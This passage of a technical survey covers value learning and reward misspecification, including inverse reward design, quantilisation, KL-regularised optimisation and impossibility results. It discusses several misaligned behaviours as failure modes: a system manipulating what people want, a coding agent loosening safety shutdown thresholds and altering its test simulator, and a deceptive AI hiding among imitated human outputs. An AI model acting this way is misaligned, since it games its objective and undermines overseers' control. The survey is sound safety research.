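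This objection seems right, because the complexity of human judgement shows that a sensible account would be long, but not that a shorter one exists. However, the objection gives no reason to expect the shortest program to divide neatly into wants and errors, and it does not rule out the account with reversed signs.

### A complete table of behaviour

The *easy goal inference problem* poses a similar difficulty that doesn't involve program length. Suppose an engineer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The engineer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is called "easy" because the engineer doesn't have to collect data or predict anything, but nobody has a general solution.

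The table records the midnight cake but doesn't mark it as a mistake. An engineer who only wants to reproduce the person's behaviour can use the table as it stands, but the resulting perfect mimic would design a city only as well as the person would. To do better, the engineer has to decide which behaviour to discard, and that depends on an account of the person's mistakes. The engineer can't use predictive accuracy to choose between such accounts, because all of them reproduce the table.

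In narrow tasks, a crude account of error is often enough to infer what someone wants. A driver who takes a wrong turn on the way home still wanted to get home. It is much less clear what someone planning a city would do if they made no errors, yet tasks like city planning are where people would most like a system to outperform them.

The engineer might not need a complete list of human mistakes. One proposal is to give people more information and more time to think, and extrapolate from how their choices change. Another is to correct only the limitations that matter for catastrophic decisions, and leave aside questions such as whether the city should look more like New York or Jakarta. Both seem easier than describing every human error, but both require someone to decide when a person's second thoughts are better than their first, and the table doesn't contain that information.

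### What the inside of the head could settle

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside the agent would help. A poker player holds two kings, which make a full house with the cards on the table. Her opponent can win only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he would. These two objectives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

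We could tell the two cases apart by looking at her reasoning. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while in the other she estimates them from his manner and calls if they are below one half. We would still need to know which state of her brain represents "my chance of winning", which is itself a hard problem. But she clearly has an objective that we can't identify from the call alone.

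Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent whose inner workings don't reveal what it wants. The agent can press either of two buttons. It starts with the first and switches to the other each time an outsider presses a third button, X. That is its whole algorithm. The agent might want to press the first button, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, with X releasing it from an annoying obligation. Or X might simply change its tastes. All the facts about the agent together don't favour any of these readings.

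One reply is that biology would settle such cases for people. If pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, we could say that X had damaged it. But this assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption, which seems reasonable given that humans use contraception.

The interpretation of a person's behaviour matters a great deal when a system can change what that person wants. Suppose a person left alone achieves 0.30 of what they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system could give them a craving that is easy to satisfy completely, but this would lower the score for their original wants to 0.29. If the system assigns a 5% probability to the interpretation that the new craving is what the person really wants, the expected value of intervening is $0.05\times1+0.95\times0.29\approx0.33$. This is higher than 0.30, so the system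 intervenes. Armstrong and Mindermann derive this incentive in general terms. A small probability on the wrong interpretation is enough, because the system can choose which craving to create.

### Several good models and no true one

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of essays on AI systems that learn human values, Steiner argues that people are like the agent with the buttons. A person is a physical system, and to say what that system wants, we have to choose how to model it, such as which processes belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things on different days. According to the last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, several models of someone's wants can fit the facts without any one of them being the true one.

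The agent from the opening of the report usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each account for two of these majority choices and make the third a systematic mistake, so the choices give no reason to prefer one ranking to the others. Perhaps a hidden fact about the agent favours one of them, but nothing in the example requires such a fact. A rule that compares options two at a time could produce the whole pattern without containing a ranking.

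A fair objection is that Steiner has shown only that wants are hard to infer, and there could still be a right answer. The argument therefore works better as a challenge than as a proof. Steiner asks anyone who favours a procedure for detecting true values to explain how it models people, justify that model, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. It is hard to see how an advocate of true values could refuse, or what would make one procedure uniquely correct.

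The two sceptical claims lead to different advice about uncertainty. Suppose ten models of someone's taste in food agree about ordinary meals, and all give a good dinner 8 out of 10. Nine of them give some bizarre new dish 2, while the tenth gives it 1,000. If the models are rival guesses at a single truth and equally likely, the system should average their scores. The dish then gets 101.8, so the system should serve it. If the models are ten ways of describing the same person, the huge score is only a sign that one description fails for this dish. Steiner takes the latter view and wants systems to avoid situations in which reasonable models of people disagree.

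This view changes what Goodhart's law means for value learning. In Steiner's version, optimisation makes one model of what people want diverge from the other models, rather than from people's true values. One can therefore at least check for the divergence without first finding those values.

Steiner's examples suggest that there can be a fact about whether a system serves people even if there is no fact about what they want. Trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collected from a pool found that the dolphins had learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Under any sensible model of the trainers, they wanted a clean pool, so the scheme failed. Sensible models commonly agree in this way in ordinary life, and when they don't, it is a warning that a surrogate objective is being applied beyond the situations in which it means much.

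### Wants that don't fit on a scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a single number is the wrong format for human wants, even when those wants are stable. A standard reward function, which scores one step at a time, can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each state includes what the person promised earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express this wish, but it is too flexible, because it can fit any sequence of choices. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else explains the purchases.

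Utility functions also require *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to rank these without thinking them equally good. If they did value them equally, a slightly higher salary in one country should make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't.

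A reward model does not record this difference. If people choose each country half the time, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same score. If a better salary then raises one score by 0.05, the fit predicts that 51% of people will choose that country, which may be about right. But a system that maximises the score will choose that country every time, even though people had not settled which one was better.

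Defenders of utility functions have long argued that gaps in preference are irrational. A person who can't compare A with B, or B with A− (a slightly worse version of A), might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory, under which an agent never accepts an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A person who follows this rule refuses A− after giving up A, and so avoids the loss while still being unable to compare B with either one. An agent can therefore lack a utility function without being exploitable in this way.

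This shows that some agents without a single objective are sensible, although it doesn't cover the agent with cyclic choices, which is inconsistent. The proposed alternative is that people build preferences from more basic values as they need them. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then trades these off as far as the context allows, and then decides. Within a narrow task, people are usually willing to make these trade-offs, so a single scale can represent their preferences there. On this view, it is reasonable to learn a reward for parking a car but not for a whole life.

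### Building an objective instead of finding one

Armstrong accepts the impossibility result and tries to get around it by constructing a utility function from a person's many partial preferences. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019) discusses this proposal in detail.

A *partial preference* compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, within the mental model a person is using at the time. Since these models are features of the person's thinking and not of their behaviour alone, the theorem about policies doesn't apply to them. Armstrong would elicit partial preferences with short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create new ones. The system then has to connect the terms in the person's mental model to things in the world, so that "rich" refers to something it can recognise.

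Next, it groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person never considered, and puts them on a common scale. It gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply. The weighted sum of these preferences is the basis of the utility function.

*Meta-preferences* are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. The system processes them from the top level down, and each level can change the weights of the levels below it. They are also meant to guide the synthesis. For example, if the person values simplicity, simple principles get more weight.

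The regretful smoker's preferences can produce different utilities, depending on how far the rules let a meta-preference change a weight. Suppose the desire to smoke has a weight of 3 and the desire to be healthy has a weight of 2, so that without meta-preferences the constructed utility favours smoking. The smoker also wishes to be free of the craving. If the rules let this meta-preference halve the craving's weight, it falls to 1.5 and the utility favours health. If they let a meta-preference reduce a weight by at most a quarter, it falls only to 2.25 and the utility still favours smoking.

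The construction avoids one form of the objection, because it isn't meant to find a true objective and so can't be faulted for missing one. But someone must still choose between rules, just as they previously had to choose between accounts of the smoker. *Reward learning summary*, an overview of this line of work, concedes that resolving conflicts within our values is closer to defining them than to discovering them. Armstrong hopes that most reasonable rules would at least avoid disasters, because a person's strong and general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would outweigh any strange result elsewhere. This is plausible for disasters that people can recognise. The smoker's case is different, because somebody could defend either result.

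Explicit rules still help, because people can inspect them, argue about them, and run several versions to see where the results differ, which they can't do when the choice is hidden in an assumption about noise.

Steiner is sympathetic to Armstrong's scheme but doubts that it would work, because it has many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years building features by hand, and large models with few hand-designed parts then did much better. Steiner is also wary of relying on meta-preferences, because people often recommend ways of reasoning about values that would be disastrous if anyone followed them. That seems a serious problem for a procedure that starts with the highest-level principles, since a bad one can change everything below it.

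Extending preferences to new situations is also difficult. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a toy system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The reward depends on the label. The system later gains the ability to change the text in the images, so the word may no longer match the expression as it did in the training data. Armstrong argues that a system's goals must change as its model of the world changes, which again requires rules for how they should change.

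### How people manage it

People seem to work out what others want all the time. *The Artificial Intentional Stance* takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, in which people predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires rather than by tracking particles. Shops, friendships and traffic all depend on this. If people can do it, perhaps the impossibility result matters little in practice.

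The everyday evidence has some weight, but much of it shows only that people can predict one another, and one can predict that someone will eat cake at midnight without knowing whether they want to. People also mostly deal with others who resemble them, and they do worse with swindlers or with strangers from very different backgrounds. In Evans and colleagues' last experiment, the people who watched the walker were almost evenly split over what the walker preferred.

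Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so observers who reach similar conclusions must share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't learn from behaviour alone. For example, people assume that others usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, which rules out the anti-rational account of the two meals. They also assume that some choices are mistakes, and that wants don't switch between lunch and midnight without a reason. And they tend to count regret as evidence that something went wrong.

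Several attempts to turn such assumptions into a formal rule have been less successful than they first appear. A commenter on *Reward learning summary* suggests favouring planners that would earn a high average reward if their goals were picked at random, arguing that evolution would favour them too. If the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the anti-rational planner averages −2 and the indifferent planner 0, so the rule counts against both. But the fully rational planner averages 2 and the friend's planner, which always takes cake at midnight, averages only 1, so the rule favours the account on which the person makes no mistakes.

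Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Suppose someone will lose a foot unless they correctly say whether a distant digit of pi is even, and they guess wrong. An observer who assumes optimal choice would conclude that they wanted to lose the foot, while one who allows for limited computation would conclude that the calculation was too hard. Resource rationality also gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. It is an attractive way to separate wants from errors, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly describe its appeal as normative. Someone who believes that people show what they really want when they stop deliberating would weigh the midnight cake differently.

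The number of such assumptions needed is disputed. A commenter on Armstrong's essay about the buttons points out that a single ordinary observation can rule out several degenerate accounts at once. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, whereas the anti-rational account implies that he would rather have been stabbed. Armstrong replies that the listed accounts are easy to rule out, but countless others remain, and adding enough constraints to exclude them all amounts to writing down the right answer by hand. The commenter thinks a few simple statistical constraints might still be good enough, but neither of them has worked out a set to test.

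Commenters on Steiner's essay raise a similar question about visitors to a foreign country, who can learn their hosts' values reasonably well if they make an honest effort. One commenter suggests that a system could do the same by finding every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, constructing cases where these extensions conflict, and asking people about those cases. Steiner answers that visitors succeed by learning the concepts their hosts use, and that a visitor who saw only a snippet of the hosts' behaviour and couldn't talk to them would do much worse. People's answers are also less reliable in the cases the system would need to ask about. People who agree about everyday matters can give very different answers about trolley problems or ideal societies, and the same person may contradict themselves.

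## The view that a fitted objective is usable if optimisation is limited

The straight line fitted earlier to $x-0.05x^2$ is wrong almost everywhere, but someone who uses it to choose $x$ can still benefit. The line always rises with $x$, so following it means choosing ever larger values, and each increase raises the true value until $x$ reaches 10. Stopping at $x=5$ gives a true value of 3.75, about twice the best value in the data, while continuing to $x=30$ gives −15.

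People who take the practical view of surrogate objectives argue that they don't have to decide whether a person has one objective, because the surrogate only needs to be roughly right where a system uses it. They say the system can stay close to behaviour that someone has checked, or it can treat the surrogate as evidence about what people want and act cautiously where that evidence is lacking.

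### Treating the reward as evidence

An engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot does well on her test maps, which contain only dirt and grass. Later it meets lava, which she never thought about, and her reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should infer which intended rewards would have led her to write this function, given the maps she had in mind.

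They score a route $\xi$ by $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists features such as the number of squares of each terrain and $w$ gives each feature a weight. The engineer writes weights $\tilde w$, but her true weights are $w^*$. The likelihood of what she wrote, given the training environment $\tilde M$, is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

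This is Boltzmann rationality applied to the act of writing a reward. Her options are all the rewards she could have written, and the value of each is how well the robot would do in training by her true standards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the robot's average feature count in training and $\tilde Z$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a few of them or pretend that the engineer gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the trained behaviour and run ordinary IRL.

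The training maps contain no lava, so the robot's lava count there is zero whatever reward function she writes. The weight on lava therefore does not affect the likelihood, and seeing her reward function does not change the uncertainty about that weight.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, though. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, and the detour takes 8 steps. Suppose also that the posterior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The short route's total reward is then −14, −4 or +6, which averages −4, while the detour's is always −8. A robot that maximises the average therefore takes the short route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use *risk-averse planning*, which samples weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst case, in this example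 the detour.

Calculating a worst case requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the robot measures every option against one action, that action scores zero under every candidate reward, and the robot takes it unless some alternative is better under all of them. In the researchers' trials, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference point. So a robot that treats its reward as evidence also stays close to what its designer has seen.

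The experiment measured how often robots entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable reward weight for it. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, and one identified it as the target. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than robots that optimised the reward as written.

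Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 numbers describing each square, with no label for lava. In the first, which is the version closest to a reward model, the researchers fitted the reward by linear regression to examples of safe terrain, and the results were about as good as before. In the second, they built the reward on top of a terrain classifier, and every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

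These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small world. The researchers also chose their planning settings by comparing them on the two simple versions, which makes success there less surprising. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers make no systematic errors. It also avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so a robot using it will avoid a pot of gold if it has never seen one.

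### Sampling from the better part of what people do

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, needs a *trusted distribution* $D$ over actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, but no posterior over rewards. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the rule. The system ranks the actions by the fitted score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution, and picks one of those at random. With $q=1$ it copies the trusted distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that picks only actions people might take.

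The guarantee takes one line. Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So for any harm $c(a)\ge 0$, including harms that nobody has thought of,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million times, the system with $q=0.01$ does so at most once in ten thousand times. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it causes a disaster every time if the top-ranked action is disastrous.

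Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. Carey (2019) restates the argument in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* A strategy that picks some action 500 times as often as people do could cause 500 times the harm, since all the harm might come from that action. If we cap that ratio at 100, the strategy with the highest expected score picks the top-ranked actions 100 times as often as people do and never picks any others. This strategy is a 0.01-quantiliser.

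Language-model training usually relies on a different limit, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. This penalty limits an average, whereas quantilisation limits each action separately. Raising the probability of one output from one in a billion to 1% makes that output ten million times more common, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a policy can reach any fitted score with almost no KL divergence and be no better than the original model. They also prove that a KL penalty allows unlimited gains in true value when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

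MIRI notes that quantilisation behaves poorly in repeated games, and a sequence of choices shows one way this can happen. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and people take each step independently 1% of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If each step makes up the top 1% of the options at its own choice, a system that samples from the top 1% at every choice separately causes the disaster every time. Quantilising whole plans restores the guarantee, but then the designer needs a way to sample and rank whole plans.

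The guarantee also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose it leaves out benefits too, and that the top 1% of actions do 99 units of hidden harm each while the rest do 1 unit of hidden good. The hidden effects of the trusted distribution average zero, so it looks harmless, but a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% does 99 units of hidden harm on average. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

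Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the aim was to move forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the fault in all three, and the quantilisers, which learned from the highest-scoring human attempts, did better each time. The strictest quantiliser, with $q=0.01$, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. One likely reason for the worse results is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

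### How much a capable optimiser would need to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much information designers would need to specify an objective well enough that optimisation need not be limited. In their model, a true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a fixed proxy $\hat r$, such as a reward model fitted to human choices. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

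They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from skilfully optimising a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot doing that might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that $\bar V$ is at least zero, and picture it as close to zero and far below $V_0$.

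Performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. This threshold can lie anywhere from $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. If the threshold is high, "catastrophe" may only mean doing worse than a robot lying on the floor.

Their first theorem bounds the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

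$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming for a fixed outcome could bring it about, using the outcome for which this average is highest.

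A special case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into $L$ groups and the environment determines which one is available, so that only one outcome in $L$ is possible in any given environment. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which group that will be, so on average the proxy's top-ranked outcome in every group must be good. Finding a good outcome in one group takes roughly the number of bits in the KL term, and because the groups have nothing in common, finding one in every group takes $L$ times as many. The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of outcomes instead of groups. Any one outcome may be unavailable to the agent, so a long list of top-ranked outcomes has to be good.

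If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If the agent could attain any particular outcome one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only 500 megabytes, but a human comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 billion comparisons. If attainability were 1%, 400 comparisons might be enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest totals of millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because they expect safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare as well as hard to attain.

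The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and uses the attainability of cells instead of individual outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, assuming that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

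The multiplier depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the multiplier stays at a million. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in about 63% of environments, and the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

Their example of an electricity grid suggests the truth is somewhere in between. A coding agent rewarded for preventing outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alters the simulator that tests its code. An agent can nearly always find a way to keep the power on. But the power also stays on for a while after someone loosens the thresholds, so "the power stays on" is too broad to be a cell with a single true value. The theorem shows convincingly that specifying a safe objective could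 take a prohibitive amount of information. Whether it does in practice depends on how well reward models generalise, which the theorem doesn't settle.

### Why a little optimisation can help

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports the case for limits. Start from a distribution $P_0$ that spreads its probability evenly over the best policies available without information. The limited agent chooses the distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

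$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{proxy reward}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that budget and some $\lambda>0$ for which the expected true reward exceeds $V_0$. This puts it above the catastrophe threshold too. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

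The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus independent random noise. At $\lambda=0$, the true value rises at a rate equal to $\eta$ times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. If two policies look equally good in advance and turn out to be worth 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01. With $\eta=0.1$, the initial slope is 0.001. Because this slope is positive, sufficiently weak optimisation must increase the true value.

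This doesn't show that gentle optimisation is safe for every fitted reward. For an arbitrary proxy, the same calculation gives the average covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. If the proxy's errors are negatively correlated with true value, that covariance can be negative, and then even the first step does harm. The simulated annotators in Horter and colleagues' experiment, who mostly preferred biased answers, would produce a proxy of this kind. The theorem also gives no way to find a good $\lambda$, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny.

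### What the limits cost

How useful a system remains under limited optimisation depends on how often people already succeed at the task. If 1% of expert attempts succeed and the score ranks those attempts highest, a 0.01-quantiliser succeeds nearly every time. If people would succeed once in a trillion attempts, $q$ has to be about one in a trillion, and the guarantee becomes worthless. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the example of a system that imitates good people. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the distribution it samples from.

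Quantilising also takes a lot of compute. The simplest way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw $1/q$ samples and return the best, so 100 samples give about 6.6 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Jermyn expects that developers would get more from training a bigger model for longer. One commenter replies that a developer could train a second model on the selected outputs, and so do the extra sampling only once. The commenter also points out that quantilisers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the models they sample from.

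Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. Customers can see a higher score but not a lower chance of a rare disaster, so a developer who keeps $q$ at 0.1 may lose business to one who lowers it to 0.01.

However, developers don't always have an incentive to optimise further. Suppose the trusted distribution averages a score of 5 with hidden harm of 0.1, while the top 10% of actions average 8 and the top 1% average 9. Hidden harm can grow by a factor of $1/q$, so after subtracting harm, copying guarantees an average of 4.9, the 0.1-quantiliser guarantees 7, and the 0.01-quantiliser guarantees only −1. A developer who bears the hidden harm would want to stop at 10%. If other people bear it, the developer has an incentive to go further, and an outside rule would have to set the limit.

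In *When to use quantilization* (2019), his less technical account, Carey says quantilisation suits only tasks where doing modestly better than a person is enough, and where the score or the demonstrations contain everything important. He leaves open whether any task that matters greatly for AI safety meets those conditions.

Designers could also keep improving the objective while the system works, so that the limit on optimisation can loosen over time. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a proxy fixed in advance, but an agent that asks its designer about uncertain outcomes needs answers only for situations that come up, not for every environment it might have faced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to be key to using their posterior well. However, people's answers are least reliable in unfamiliar cases.

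### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares sampling from mostly safe actions to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, where the pick is probably safe. The essay also raises the problem of where the distribution of actions would come from. Nobody can write down the distribution of sensible human actions, so the obvious substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Jermyn imagines prompting a language model to answer as a good and capable person, but the model might play someone who only believes they are good. A small $q$ adds another danger because it limits the sample to the highest-scoring answers, which could include those of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human.

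Even a careful imitator can be a poor substitute for actual human behaviour. Suppose people cause a certain disaster one time in a million, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. A 0.01-quantiliser built on the imitator could then cause the disaster one time in ten.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that more training data does not reliably fix this. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable account of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each account has a variant in which people behave the same until some unprecedented event, then maximise the AI system's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer. If it is 20 bits longer, for example, the imitator gives it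 about a millionth of the original's weight. No amount of data from before the event changes that ratio, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward.

After a simple, unprecedented event, a system can pursue its reward almost without restraint while its total KL divergence from the imitator is only about 20 bits, even if the people it imitates would never do so. More data helps only as such events occur and fewer remain, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty and found that it exploited the probability that the imitator still assigned to simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic.

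Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything the person might do. In theory this solves the problem, because the system can no longer amplify actions that the imitator merely failed to rule out. Computing such an imitator exactly is impossible in practice, and they had no approximation good enough to test.

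## Whether small errors about behaviour stay small in the fitted reward

Nobody will ever have an exact model of how people choose. Recovering people's objectives by modelling their mistakes therefore works only if approximate models are good enough and better models yield better rewards. Hong and colleagues prove one theorem that counts against these conditions and another that supports them, then test which better describes what happens in practice.

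### A quirk that fools the fit

The discouraging theorem is about continuous actions, such as choosing where to set a dial. For any behavioural model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every possible reward. Yet the squared distance between that person's true reward parameters and the fitted ones is more than half the largest possible value.

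In the example, the dial runs from 0 to 1, and a single unknown number $\theta$ describes what the person wants, with $\theta$ near 0 meaning a low setting and $\theta$ near 1 a high one. The analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is almost correct. But when $\theta$ is almost exactly 0, the person is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a setting in one tiny interval near the top of the dial. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial's width, the person still lands in it less than once in a thousand tries, and the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies is only about 0.01 nats. If the analyst sees a single choice and it falls in that interval, the fit puts $\theta$ near 1, while a correct model of this person would put it near 0.

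The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most likely one, but on a continuous dial, the most likely setting can be one the person hardly ever picks. Hong and colleagues doubt that such cases would arise naturally, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are. A large sample of this person's choices would consist almost entirely of ordinary ones, and the fit would be nearly right.

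### When the error has a bound

The encouraging theorem needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount $c$. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the fitted one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

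$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the person actually visits.

With unlimited data, the assumed model's average log loss at the true reward is exactly the KL divergence above the lowest loss any model could achieve. The fitted reward can't beat that lowest loss, so its loss is below the true reward's by at most the divergence. But the loss has curvature of at least $c$, so a reward at distance $d$ from the fitted one has a loss at least $cd^2/2$ higher. For the true reward, $d^2$ is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which the analyst chose and can check, although Hong and colleagues impose it on the true policy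 as well.

The bound is linear in the squared error, so the limit on the error shrinks only as the square root of the divergence. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two options whose rewards differ by an unknown amount between −2 and 2. For a Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, $c$ is about 0.105. A divergence of 0.01 nats then allows an error of up to 0.44 in the fitted gap, and halving that limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. Widening the range makes $c$ smaller and the bound looser, because choices between very unequal options give little information about how unequal they are.

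Hong and colleagues give a simple case where the condition fails. On a three-by-three grid, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, and moving up is the best choice when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 10, the move becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, so someone who nearly always moves up could have $\theta$ near 0 or near 10. If the analyst sees only this choice, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can determine which of the two values the fit returns.

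They also bound the divergence itself for two particular biases. If the person discounts by $\gamma^*$ per step and the analyst assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500 nats. No policy over five actions is ever more than 1.6 nats from choosing at random, so the bound is useless at that size of error, even though it does shrink in proportion to the error. A similar bound for people with false beliefs about the dynamics has the same weakness when they plan far ahead.

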